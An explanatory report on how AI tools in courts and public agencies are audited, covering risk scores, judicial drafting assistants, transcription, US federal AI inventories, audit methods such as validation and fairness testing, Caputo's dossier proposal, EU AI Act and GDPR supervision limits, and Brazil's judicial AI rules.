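# Auditing AI in Public Courts: State Auditors and the Question of Who Checks Them

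## How AI is used in courts and public decisions, and what an audit of it involves

Courts and public agencies use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, search case law, draft orders, transcribe hearings and process benefit claims. Some of this software is little more than a statistical scoring sheet, while some runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An audit is a structured examination of such a system, its records and its use against stated criteria, by someone other than the people who built or run it. Few people object to audits in principle, but there is disagreement about who should do them, who should check the auditors, and whether state auditors have the skill and independence for the job.

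### The systems in use

A risk assessment tool is software that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss a court date. According to Warren, Ballard and Anderson's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026), these tools usually take a person's prior arrests, charges, convictions, age and supervision history and produce a probability or a category such as "high risk". Judges see the result at bail hearings and sentencing, and probation officers use it to decide how closely to supervise someone. COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment are two widely used American examples. The federal prison system uses PATTERN to score inmates' risk of reoffending, and the score affects which programmes they enter and whether they can earn a shorter sentence. People still disagree about whether tools like these are AI. Warren and colleagues use a deliberately broad definition that includes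 them. The label matters little to an auditor, because a wrong weight can keep someone in jail whether it is in a simple formula or a neural network.

Research and drafting assistants for judges are newer. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) reports that the Michigan Supreme Court began using one called Learned Hand in the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal, and that Los Angeles County now has its own pilot. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, feeds filings into a tool that returns a timeline of the case. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has reached a decision.

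*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which Rodriguez co-wrote, surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges by email in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, mainly for legal research, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Nearly four in five judges in the sample did not reply, so these figures could be too high or too low. Judges who are enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, and those who use it quietly may have been less likely to.

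Rules on AI in courts vary widely. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that judges in New York's courts may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes stricter rules in India and the European Union. In July 2025, India's Kerala High Court barred its district judges from using generative AI for decisions or legal reasoning, but allowed it for translation and administrative work if someone verifies the output. Under the EU's AI Act, software that helps a judge research, interpret or apply the law counts as high-risk and must be documented and tested.

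Speech-to-text systems turn the audio of a hearing into searchable text. Ireland's Courts Service tested one on recordings from courthouses across the country, partly because it was worried about regional accents, and staff checked more than 30,000 words by hand. The service reported a word error rate of 2.2% and found poor audio a bigger obstacle than accents, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). A word error rate is roughly the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words spoken, so 2.2% means about 22 errors per 1,000 words. It counts a missing "um" the same as a missing "not", so it is a crude guide to the quality of a court record. The Irish service tells users to check the audio before relying on the text.

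The courts service in England and Wales plans to test an in-house tool, Justice Transcribe, on Crown Court hearings to see whether it can meet required accuracy standards, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*. The Law Gazette reports that the service has already piloted transcription software for judges who hear immigration and asylum cases. American court reporters are more cautious. Their association backs a bill that would give a task force 18 months to study the technology, and in FedScoop's *US courts would study AI speech-to-text under bipartisan, bicameral bill* (2026), its president described outages at a courthouse in Kansas. After an outage, a witness might have to repeat distressing testimony that was not recorded.

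Agencies also use AI on their own claims and cases. The US Social Security Administration reports 17 uses that support service delivery and benefits processing, about half of its reported AI uses. The Justice Department reports AI meant to reduce the backlog at the office that handles its immigration litigation. These systems vary in how much they decide on their own. Warren and colleagues distinguish between justice software that acts alone, software that needs a person to approve each action, and software that only advises. Risk assessment tools are nearly always labeled "advisory", but Warren and colleagues say the tools' scores often shape the outcome.

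### How much of it there is

The fullest public count of government AI is the US federal inventory, a list that agencies submit each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported 3,611 entries in the 2025 edition, 445 of them "high-impact". The Justice Department accounts for 314. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* counted 315 in the department's own version, 114 of them high-impact. The department therefore has under 9% of all entries but about a quarter of the high-impact ones. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts 170 of the department's uses under law enforcement. A year earlier, the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* had 241 entries.

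These totals include systems that are not in operation. Only 1,040 of the 3,611 entries were in deployment, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a little-known site that rebuilt its figures from OMB's data file. The totals also omit some uses. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify some off-the-shelf commercial products without listing each use, though they must list anything high-impact. Growth rates are even less reliable. GovExec reports growth of 105% in a year and Brookings 69%, because they start from different totals for 2024, and NASA alone went from 18 entries to 425 after it began to include research projects that it had previously left out. The largest gap for a study of courts is that the inventory covers only the executive branch, so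 it excludes any drafting tools that judges use.

Classifying a use as "high-impact" also takes judgment, because the term applies where AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found another 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out, many on the ground that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called the definition "extremely narrow". It fits court work especially badly, because a judge who reads a risk score alongside the police report and the lawyers' arguments could always deny that the score was the principal basis, even if it changed the decision.

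Agencies' descriptions of their own software are not always reliable either. The Justice Department labels PATTERN, which calculates a risk score from an inmate's record, "agentic", a word for AI that plans and carries out steps by itself. PATTERN does not seem to fit that definition, and Warren and colleagues class it with rule-based or hybrid systems.

For high-impact uses, agencies must report on testing, impact assessment, monitoring and routes of appeal. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. Of 445 high-impact uses, AI Analytics counts 16 with an established route of appeal and 317 for which the agency gave no answer. An agency that left a field blank may have done the work, but nobody outside the agency can tell. A longer form would not fix this, because every entry in the inventory is the agency's own account.

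### What an auditor does

An audit replaces the self-description with an examination by someone else. The developer is whoever made the system, and the deployer is the court or agency that uses it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish internal audits, done by an organisation's own staff, from external ones, and note that outsiders seldom find internal audits credible, partly because the results rarely leave the organisation. A state auditor is any public body that examines other public bodies' systems. The term covers supreme audit institutions (national audit offices that usually report to parliament), regulators, and inspectorates, which supervise one field of government, often from inside the responsible ministry. An inspectorate carried out the Dutch audit of probation software discussed later.

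Suppose a state auditor examines a county court that scores defendants from 0 to 10 before their bail hearings.

The auditor first needs **criteria** to judge the system against. These can come from a statute, official guidance, the purchase contract or the developer's own specification. When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined AI at 23 civilian agencies, it drew its criteria from executive orders, OMB guidance and a law, then compared the agencies' data with them and interviewed officials. For the bail tool, reasonable criteria might be that the code matches the specification, that the scores predict missed court dates in this county, and that errors do not affect one group much more than another. A different use would need different criteria. Roberts (2026) argues in *Critical Case Studies* that, across criminal justice, the same technology raises different questions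 depending on who uses it, for what purpose and on whom.

How much an audit can find often depends on the auditor's **access** to the tool. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the tool's inputs and outputs. The auditor can submit two invented defendants who differ only in age and see that the 24-year-old scores 7 and the 25-year-old scores 5. With white-box access, the auditor also sees the code, parameters and data, and can find the line that adds two points for anyone under 25. Black-box testing works well on small tools. A tool with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 possible combinations, which a laptop can score in a moment. But forty such inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a language model that reads free text has no finite list of inputs to test.

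Even white-box access is less useful if documentation is missing. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming. A company, rather than the court, may also hold the files. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed the origin.

The auditor next **checks the code against the specification**. This tedious work catches faults that no argument about fairness would reveal. The auditor takes perhaps 200 past cases, works out each score by hand from the specification, and compares the results with the scores on file. If the specification gives the two extra points only to defendants under 23, but the code gives them to everyone under 25, then every defendant aged 23 or 24 has had a score two points too high, and judges have been using those scores in bail decisions.

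A tool can predict badly even if its code is correct. **Validation** means testing a tool's predictions against what later happened to people like those it scores. The auditor might take 1,000 defendants whom the court released two years ago. If 90 of the 200 with a high rating missed a court date (45%), against 120 of the 800 with a low rating (15%), the ratings help predict missed court dates in this county. They may be less predictive in another county, so a developer's validation study from somewhere else is weak evidence. Defendants whom the judge kept in jail had no chance to miss a court date, so the test covers only people whom judges thought safe enough to release. Tests of tools that predict reoffending are also limited because the records show arrests rather than offences.

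Validation studies commonly report two measures, calibration and AUC. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual rates. Of 100 defendants given a 20% risk of missing court, about 20 should miss it; if 35 do, the tool understates the risk at that level. AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the tool ranks defendants. When each defendant who missed court is paired with each one who turned up, AUC is the share of pairs in which the one who missed court had the higher score. If two defendants who missed court scored 8 and 5, and two who turned up scored 6 and 2, the tool ranks three of the four pairs correctly (it fails on 5 against 6), for an AUC of 0.75. Coin-flipping would give 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

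A tool can have a good AUC and terrible calibration, or the reverse. Halving every predicted probability doesn't change the ranking of defendants, so the AUC stays the same, but a defendant with a true risk of 40% now appears as a 20% risk. If the tool instead gives all 1,000 defendants the county average of 21%, its calibration is perfect, but its AUC is 0.5 and it is useless for distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

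Good overall numbers can also hide **differences between groups**. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 defendants, 60% of those with a high rating and 20% of those with a low rating miss court.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | 75 | 25 |
| Low rating | 25 | 75 |
| Missed court | 50 | 30 |
| Turned up | 50 | 70 |
| Turned up despite a high rating | 30 | 10 |
| False alarms, as a share of those who turned up | 60% | 14% |

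A rating means the same thing in both groups, so the tool treats them equally on calibration. Yet a reliable member of group A is about four times as likely to get a high rating as a reliable member of group B. When the groups' actual rates differ, an imperfect tool generally cannot equalise both measures. The auditor cannot determine by further testing which measure the court ought to care about, so someone must already have specified it in the criteria. Much of the long dispute over COMPAS, which began when the news organisation ProPublica audited the tool and reported racial bias, is about this choice.

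The auditor then looks at **how staff use the output**, because the harm a tool does depends partly on whether people misread it or ignore it. New York's court technology division approves AI tools before judges may use them, but as *From Process to Evidence* points out, its approval means that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a given task. To find out whether it does, the auditor has to read logs, interview staff and spend time in the courthouse. In the bail court, the auditor would count how often judges depart from the recommendation. If they follow it in 980 of 1,000 hearings, that looks like deference, though they might have decided the same way without any score. The auditor would therefore pull the cases in which the score was plainly wrong and see whether judges still followed it. For a transcription tool like the Irish one, the auditor would find out whether anybody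 plays the audio to check the transcript.

Finally, the auditor **reports** and later **follows up**. GAO's examination ended in 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, 15 of which were to update their AI inventories to include required information and align the data with guidance. Recommendations are not binding. Follow-up, the easiest step to skip, means checking whether the deployer changed the code, retrained the staff or did nothing.

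### Who checks the checker

An auditor can go wrong at each of these steps, by picking criteria that happen to suit the deployer, accepting an incomplete file or misreading the code. Verma and colleagues stress that AI auditing lacks the established tools, metrics and expertise that financial auditors rely on, so two competent teams could examine the same bail tool and reach different verdicts. The government whose software a state auditor examines may also control the auditor's budget or appoint its head. Somebody else could check the auditor, but that second checker would have its own criteria, limits on access and interests, so the same doubt would apply to it. Each checker could need another in turn, so somebody has to decide where the checking ends.

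Views on who should audit AI in courts tend to fall into four groups. Some would give the job to state auditors, which can have legal powers to demand records and a duty to publish what they find. Others would leave it to the courts themselves, because an outside body that inspects how judges use software comes close to inspecting how they decide cases, and many laws shield that work, known as their judicial capacity, from outside supervision. A third group relies on defendants, their lawyers and outside researchers, who have the strongest motive to look closely. The newest proposal is to have AI systems examine other AI systems, or whole bodies of decisions. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could let courts, legislators and the public question large government records at far lower cost than human experts can.

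## The case for auditors run by the state

The first argument for state auditors is access. A defendant can ask for the code behind a risk score, and a researcher can ask the company that sells it, but either may be refused. A legislature can give a public body the right to see the files.

Few people who appeal a benefit refusal could pay an expert to examine a language model, and the sum at stake in one claim would rarely justify the fee. A state auditor does the work once, at public expense, and the result helps everyone whose claim went through the system, including people who never appealed. Caputo adds that if an agency learns about faults only through lawsuits, somebody has to suffer harm before anyone examines the system.

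The strongest argument is probably that an auditor can examine many more cases than a lawyer or an appeal can. Suppose that a benefits agency's software recommends approval for 40% of claims based on chronic pain, and that a new version cuts this to 25%. A lawyer with 20 such clients would expect eight approvals under the old version and five under the new one. But even under the old version, chance alone would produce five or fewer about one time in eight, so the lawyer would have little evidence to show a judge. An auditor with 1,000 of these claims would see approvals fall from about 400 to 250, which chance could not plausibly explain. An appeal deals with only one claim, and each refusal may look defensible by itself.

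These advantages come from a state auditor's legal position and do not make the auditor competent. An auditor with access to every file may still not know what to look for, and an agency can ignore a good report. A workable scheme therefore has to specify what the agency must hand over, when it must do so again, and what happens if it doesn't.

### Caputo's proposal

American agencies must keep a record of the information they considered, the alternatives they weighed and their reasons, and courts review that record. Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, thinks this review fails when a modern AI system contributes to the decision. The system's "reasons", if it has any, are in patterns of activity inside a neural network that people cannot yet interpret. A court could demand an explanation in ordinary language, but the agency might supply a plausible story unrelated to what produced the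 output.

A judge can tell whether an agency validated a model of air pollution, tested it and monitored it afterwards, but not whether the model uses the right parameters. He would therefore have auditors check that the system behaves as the agency claims, and courts check that the agency went through the audit properly.

Caputo would have the agency compile a "Model and System Dossier", a file that joins the administrative record whenever the agency adopts an AI system for making rules or deciding cases. The detail would depend on the stakes, so software that recommends refusing disability benefits would need extensive documentation, unlike software that sorts incoming mail. OMB already asks agencies for some of this information, but Caputo's version would have a basis in statute, so people could challenge a decision in court over gaps in the file.

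AI systems change after an agency adopts them, so Caputo adds a "material-model-change trigger", which requires new process when an update significantly changes outcomes, the factors that drive the outputs, the effects on particular groups, or the system's basic architecture. Agencies would stop updating their software if every adjustment required a full public procedure, but with no requirement at all, an agency could tighten its rules for benefits by retraining a model without telling anyone.

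Agencies that comply would receive "deference to audit". US courts have often deferred to agencies because of their expertise. Under Caputo's proposal, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision is reasonable only if the agency has produced the dossier, tested the system, kept up its monitoring and obtained independent verification. An agency that skips this work would face more sceptical review.

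### A benefits agency replaces its model

Take the agency with the chronic pain claims, and say that it decides 100,000 disability claims a year. Its old software is a scoring formula that relies heavily on work history. The new one is a language model that reads the medical file and recommends approval or refusal to an examiner, who makes the decision. Caputo suggests nine elements for the dossier, and for this agency they might look like this:

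| Element | What the agency would record |
|---|---|
| Identity, scope and decision role | The model only recommends; examiners see every case and depart from its advice in 3% of them |
| Data provenance | Training data comes from past claims, with few cases of long COVID |
| Performance evaluation | Error rates on closed claims, broken down by type of claim and group of claimant |
| Stress testing | Attempts to fool the model, for example with padded medical letters, and what the agency fixed |
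| Monitoring plan | How staff will notice a decline in accuracy, and what level sets off a review |
| Explainability and traceability | The model cites pages in the file, but its written reasons may not be the real ones |
| Change log | Each version, with its date and the reason for the change |
| Governance | The official who owns the system and those who can authorise changes |
| Vendor constraints | The agency's audit rights, and what the vendor keeps secret and why |

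Before the switch, the agency runs both systems on 10,000 closed claims and counts the recommended approvals.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chronic pain claims | 400 (40%) | 250 (25%) |
| 9,000 other claims | 3,400 (38%) | 3,450 (38%) |
| All 10,000 claims | 3,800 (38%) | 3,700 (37%) |

Caputo wants agencies to set thresholds for outcomes in advance. If this agency chose a threshold of two percentage points for the overall approval rate, the new model would pass, because the rate moved by only one point. The trigger still applies because one group of claimants does much worse, the architecture is new, and the model relies on medical evidence where the formula relied on work history, so claimants need to know to send different documents. The agency has to update the dossier, give notice and explain the effect it expects, which is about 1,500 fewer recommended approvals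 for people with chronic pain over a full year with the same mix of claims.

None of this proves that the new model is wrong, since the old formula may have been too generous. To find out, an auditor could ask experienced examiners to decide a sample of the pain claims again without seeing either recommendation. Without such a check, a dossier would describe the change accurately but leave open whether it was an improvement.

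Caputo is less clear about how much process the agency owes. An updated dossier with notice and an explanation demands less than notice-and-comment, the procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and answers the public's comments. But he also argues that if a model change materially alters the standard the agency applies, the agency has amended its rule and must follow the usual procedure for amending one. The fall in pain approvals could reflect a more careful reading of the files or a stricter standard for pain, and an agency in a hurry will say it was the more careful reading.

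Now a claimant with chronic pain is refused and sues. The court presumes that the model is sound if the agency did everything required, but not if the agency never gave notice or nobody independent verified its testing. When the presumption applies, the claimant cannot win merely by arguing that language models are untrustworthy, but can still use the agency's own dossier against it. The dossier shows a drop from 40% to 25%, and if the agency never investigated it, the claimant can point the judge to that specific flaw. A vendor that pleads trade secrecy might have to give its files to the court and the claimant's experts under a confidentiality order.

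If the claimant wins, the court must choose a remedy. Setting aside every decision since the switch could leave 100,000 people waiting, most of them unaffected by the fault. Caputo suggests it may be better to send the matter back to the agency and let existing decisions stand, though he accepts that a court may have to set them aside if the system systematically refused eligible people. In this case the court could probably limit the remedy to refused pain claims.

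The presumption puts claimants at a disadvantage. A claimant without a lawyer is unlikely to get through a technical file and find the relevant row. Because the court now starts out favoring the agency, a careless audit may leave that claimant worse off than no audit at all. The choice of auditor therefore matters a great deal.

### Who would carry out the audits

Caputo wants several bodies to share the auditing, and he admits a weakness in each. Agencies would have their own audit units to set documentation standards and check that staff meet them. These units would know the systems well, but they might lack independence or have the same blind spots as the teams they review, so he calls them necessary but insufficient.

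External government auditors would come next. GAO already evaluates agencies' technology programmes, and inspectors general, the watchdogs attached to individual agencies, could investigate failures and test whether the internal units do their job. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, could advise on what a dossier should contain for a given use. All of these bodies would need more technical capacity, however, and Congress would have to pay for it.

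For the highest-stakes systems, Caputo proposes a central review modelled on how the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) examines major regulations before agencies issue them. A single office reviewing systems across government could spot a fault that several agencies share, but it would need technical staff. Caputo says it is unclear where this office should sit, and suggests OIRA itself or a new unit within the Office of Management and Budget. Either choice would put the reviewer inside the White House, under the same president who directs most of the agencies it reviews.

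### The European route

Caputo's scheme is for agencies and builds on the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not cover courts, so a county's bail tool would fall outside it. The EU's AI Act covers both courts and agencies and already gives public supervisors powers over them, although its main duties have not yet taken effect.

The Act reserves its strictest general requirements for "high-risk" uses. Recital 61, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, justifies including the courts on the grounds that AI there may affect democracy, the rule of law, individual freedoms and the right to a fair trial and an effective remedy. It names bias, errors and opacity as the dangers. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Regulation?") by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) explains that high-risk systems must be sufficiently accurate and robust, and must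 meet requirements on risk management, data, transparency, human oversight and security.

Most court software is not subject to these duties. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a tool that drafts judgments as high-risk, along with one that reads the facts of a case and selects precedents to fit them. It does not classify a keyword search of case law as high-risk, or a tool that builds a chronology from the evidence without drawing conclusions from it. Speech-to-text software is also excluded, even where errors in a transcript may affect someone's fundamental rights, because the classification depends on what the software is for, and transcription does not interpret facts or law. Yet a missing "not" could reverse the meaning of a witness's testimony. The Commission's reading may also change. According to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification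 on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), its guidance on classification is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

Risk assessment tools come under a separate entry, on law enforcement, where the difficulty is deciding whether a simple tool counts as AI. The Dutch probation service uses a tool called OxRec when it advises judges. Researchers chose its factors, and a statistical method from the 1970s set their weights using data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners. In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate concluded that OxRec had learned from data and was therefore AI, but that three other tools, used for male sex offenders, were not. Bijlsma and colleagues find the reasoning on OxRec plausible but not conclusive. They point out that computer scientists usually call equally simple methods, such as those in spam filters, machine learning, while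 criminologists call them statistics.

The dispute affects which software the Act's supervisors can examine, because software that does not count as AI falls outside the Act. The inspectorate could still examine all four tools, because it was checking whether the probation service used algorithms responsibly. This is a practical argument for state auditors with a general mandate over a field of government. However, the inspectorate might not be the supervisor under the Act, since a draft Dutch law gives that role for high-risk uses to the data protection authority.

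*Article 74* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires member states to appoint either their data protection authorities or other bodies that meet the same conditions to supervise AI in law enforcement and justice. These authorities may not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. Developers must give them full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data they need for their work. To get source code, an authority must make a reasoned request, show that it needs the code to judge compliance, and have already exhausted tests based on the developer's data and documents or found them insufficient. An auditor who suspects that a bail tool adds points for the wrong age group may therefore have to test the tool using the developer's data and documents before seeing the code.

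The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, keeps this supervision at national level. The Commission's AI Office now has sole charge of many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, but not of those for the administration of justice. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documents through the national supervisor, which must request them from the developer or the court if necessary.

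The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties for the uses discussed here from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up their authorities. The delay also covers the high-risk classification, so at the end of 2026 a supervisor has no high-risk requirements in force to check a court's drafting tool against.

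Older systems have longer to comply. If a developer first sells a drafting assistant in November 2027, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers another copy that a court installs in 2029. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Until then, the European test is narrower than Caputo's because it depends on design. Retraining the benefits model on new claims might change who gets approved without changing the model's design. Caputo's test would clearly cover that, but the European one might not.

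### A narrower American bill

A much smaller proposal is before Congress. The U.S. Congress' *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026), which two senators introduced on 19 March with a companion bill in the House, would create a task force on speech-to-text software, the technology that the Commission leaves out of the high-risk category. This is the bill that the court reporters' association supports. FedScoop reported that the judiciary would set up the task force, but the Senate text gives the job to the Attorney General, acting through the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm. The sponsors presented the bill as a measure for federal courts, but the text also covers state courts.

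The task force would have 15 members. Four would be federal employees, such as judges, court clerks or prosecutors. The other 11 would come from outside the federal government and could not work for, represent or take money from any company that develops or sells AI. All 15 would need expertise in making court records or in the technology courts use for them. They would have 18 months to report on, among other things, whether the software alters the words of people with accents, dialects or speech impediments, and whether it raises costs for litigants. They would also consider whether each transcript should carry data showing which tool and version produced it and what the tool changed. Such data would resemble a small part of Caputo's change log.

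The bill is a weak model for state audit. The task force would have no power to demand code, data or recordings, and its members would be unpaid. It would also dissolve after delivering its report, so it could not check the updates vendors made later. The bill's rule against industry ties is stricter than anything in Caputo's proposal, but its expertise requirement centres on court records, so members may know much more about transcripts than about machine learning.

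### Whether audit becomes paperwork

One objection is that agencies will learn to produce impressive files and auditors will learn to approve them routinely. Caputo's history of American administration supports this objection. A recent revision of the US air quality standard for fine particles, he writes, took three years to change one number, with 700,000 comments to process and a 200-page preamble. Each requirement in that process had a purpose when somebody added it, and a nine-part dossier could just as easily become a formality.

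Part of his answer is that agencies and courts will adopt AI through the procedures they already have, so a reform has to fit those procedures. He also hopes researchers will eventually be able to inspect a model's aims and reasoning directly, which would make some procedures unnecessary, though he concedes that the techniques may never get that far.

His main answer is about cost. He argues that, in the past, the cost of overseeing government rose at least as fast as government's complexity. AI could break this pattern, because checking work is generally cheaper than doing it and auditors can reuse their tests. The saving on volume is easy to believe. If an audit of the benefits model costs $500,000, it costs $5 per claim for 100,000 claims and $2.50 per claim for 200,000.

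But volume is easier to handle than frequent changes to the system. If the vendor makes six material changes a year and each needs a fresh audit at the same price, the audits cost $3 million a year, or $30 a claim. Reusable tests would lower that, though nobody knows by how much. Complexity is harder still. An auditor can test the agency's old scoring formula far more thoroughly than the language model that replaced it, so the more capable system is also more expensive to check, whereas Caputo's argument depends on it being cheaper.

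He acknowledges the risk. If the cost of audits rises in proportion to the complexity of the models, he writes, the dossier is just more paperwork and his proposal fails. Agencies that tried the scheme could settle the question by publishing what each audit cost, how complex the model was, and whether the auditors tested the system themselves or only read the file.

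## The case for courts supervising their own AI

Governments are often parties in court. They prosecute people, defend refusals of benefits and asylum, and litigate tax disputes. Those who want courts to supervise their own AI start from this fact, because a state auditor with powers over a judge's software belongs to the same state that the judge may be about to rule against.

Suppose the tribunal that hears appeals against the benefits agency from the previous section gives its judges a drafting assistant. An auditor who can inspect the assistant's logs can read what a judge asked it before she ruled against the agency. If the auditor also scores judges, a report might show that she rejects the assistant's draft in 30% of appeals while her colleagues reject it in 10%. Even though nobody has told her to change anything, she knows that her rejections are being counted. An auditor who can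 suspend the assistant could do so a month before 2,000 appeals are due, which would suit an agency that gains from delay.

Even an auditor's choice of criteria can interfere with judging. An auditor who calls a drafting tool faulty because it proposes allowing too many appeals has to decide how many would be right, which is the tribunal's job.

Judges also regard what the software produces for them as their own work. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes interviews with 12 UK judges who were open to using AI for research and summaries but insisted on personal responsibility for all of its output. If judges are responsible for the output, auditing it is hard to separate from auditing them. Courts can also argue that they already have ways to catch mistakes, since judges give reasons and the losing side can usually appeal.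 But appeals can miss a pattern like the drop in chronic pain approvals.

The argument is stronger against an inspectorate inside a ministry than against a national audit office that reports to parliament. The worry about independence also applies to whoever buys the courts' AI tools, which may be further than the argument's supporters want to take it. Judges in England and Wales have had Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their official platform since April 2025, and the courts service there is an agency of the Ministry of Justice. A ministry that pays for a judge's software can stop paying for it without any audit powers.

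### Where European law draws the line

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives this argument its clearest legal form. Article 55(3) bars data protection authorities from supervising how courts handle personal data when "acting in their judicial capacity". A dispute about photocopies required the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) to decide how broadly that phrase applies.

In 2018 the communication department of the Dutch Council of State, which hears administrative appeals, gave a journalist papers from a pending case to help reporters follow the hearing. The papers showed one party's national identification number and the name and address of that party's representative. The party and the representative complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which replied that it had no power over the court.

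The CJEU's *X, Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022) agreed with the authority. The judges relied on recital 20 of the GDPR, which protects the judiciary's independence in its judicial tasks, "including decision-making". The word "including" implies that judicial tasks extend beyond deciding cases. On this reading, an outside authority has no competence wherever its supervision would be likely, directly or indirectly, to influence judges' independence or weigh on their decisions. The judges held that this covered a court's choice of which papers to show a reporter, and they did not require an example of a regulator pressuring a judge.

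One of the complainants argued that the exemption was invalid because it did not require countries to set up any other supervision. The CJEU answered that the legislature had ruled out only an external supervisor, and that recital 20 allows for bodies within the judicial system. However, the recital does not require countries to create such bodies.

The AI Act uses the same phrase but keeps an outside supervisor, whereas the GDPR removes one. Under Article 74, the supervisor's work must "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities", in the wording that the European Commission reproduces. The supervisor can therefore probably test a drafting assistant at the company that sells it, but not inspect the logs of a judge who used it. This distinction is harder to apply when a court builds its own tool, because the court is then also the developer.

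Neither provision lists court software, and the Dutch case was about personal data rather than AI. Applied by analogy, the CJEU's test might sort common tools like this:

| Tool or use | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant, as the vendor builds and tests it | Open to outside audit | Tests on invented or closed cases affect no pending decision |
| Drafting assistant, as a judge uses it | Judicial capacity | The logs show how the judge reached a decision |
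| Risk score, as a probation service calculates it | Open to outside audit | The probation service is not a court |
| Risk score, as a judge relies on it | Judicial capacity | It forms part of the sentencing decision |
| Transcription of hearings | Probably judicial capacity | Judges rely on the record |
| Software that assigns cases to judges | Probably judicial capacity | The choice of judge can change the result |
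| Payroll and building access | Open to outside audit | They have no plausible effect on rulings |

The same tool can be used by both an agency outside the courts and a judge. This is why an inspectorate could examine the Dutch probation service's risk tools, but examining how judges weighed the scores would have raised the independence problem. Transcription is the use most likely to go unsupervised. The Commission leaves it out of the AI Act's high-risk category, and a data protection authority may have no power over it when a court runs it, so a bad transcript could escape review under both the AI Act and data protection law.

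### How judiciaries supervise themselves

Brazil has unusually detailed rules. Its National Council of Justice (CNJ) is a constitutional body that began by overseeing the administration and discipline of the courts and now also regulates their technology. Its members include judges, prosecutors, lawyers and representatives of civil society, according to *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2026). The council's AI rules, *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), apply to the whole judiciary except the Supreme Federal Court, an exception Tamer notes in *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro* (2025).

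The resolution bans some tools, including those that predict reoffending from people's traits or behaviour as grounds for judicial decisions. A tool like COMPAS would probably be unlawful under it. The court that builds or buys a permitted tool also classifies its risk. The CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) counts profiling people and weighing evidence among the high-risk uses. High-risk tools require an impact assessment, regular audits and continuous monitoring, which gives a busy court a reason to avoid that label.

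A national committee can overrule the court's classification and order an audit. The bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have seats on it and can speak, but only members from the CNJ, the courts, and the judges' schools and associations can vote. If there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights, the bar and prosecutors can see its impact assessment and ask the committee to consider an audit.

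Courts must publish the conclusions of their impact assessments, and the CNJ must publish a list of court AI tools with the risk level of each. The committee must also publish an annual report of audit results. A judge who drafts a ruling with generative AI may choose whether to mention it, but the court's internal system must record the use automatically, so an auditor could find out even if the parties could not. If a tool proves discriminatory, the remedy is to suspend, correct or withdraw it.

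Much of this depends on a national register called Sinapses, where courts have to enter their AI tools. Few courts were using it, according to the minutes of the committee's meeting on 7 November 2025 (CNJ, *Ata N. 2395889*, 2025). Two days before the meeting, the committee's officials had written to courts around the country to ask what AI projects they had, with ten days to answer. Almost eight months after the resolution, the body responsible for supervising court AI was still finding out which projects existed. To its credit, the CNJ published the minutes. The committee resolved to diagnose the problem and reconsider what the register is for.

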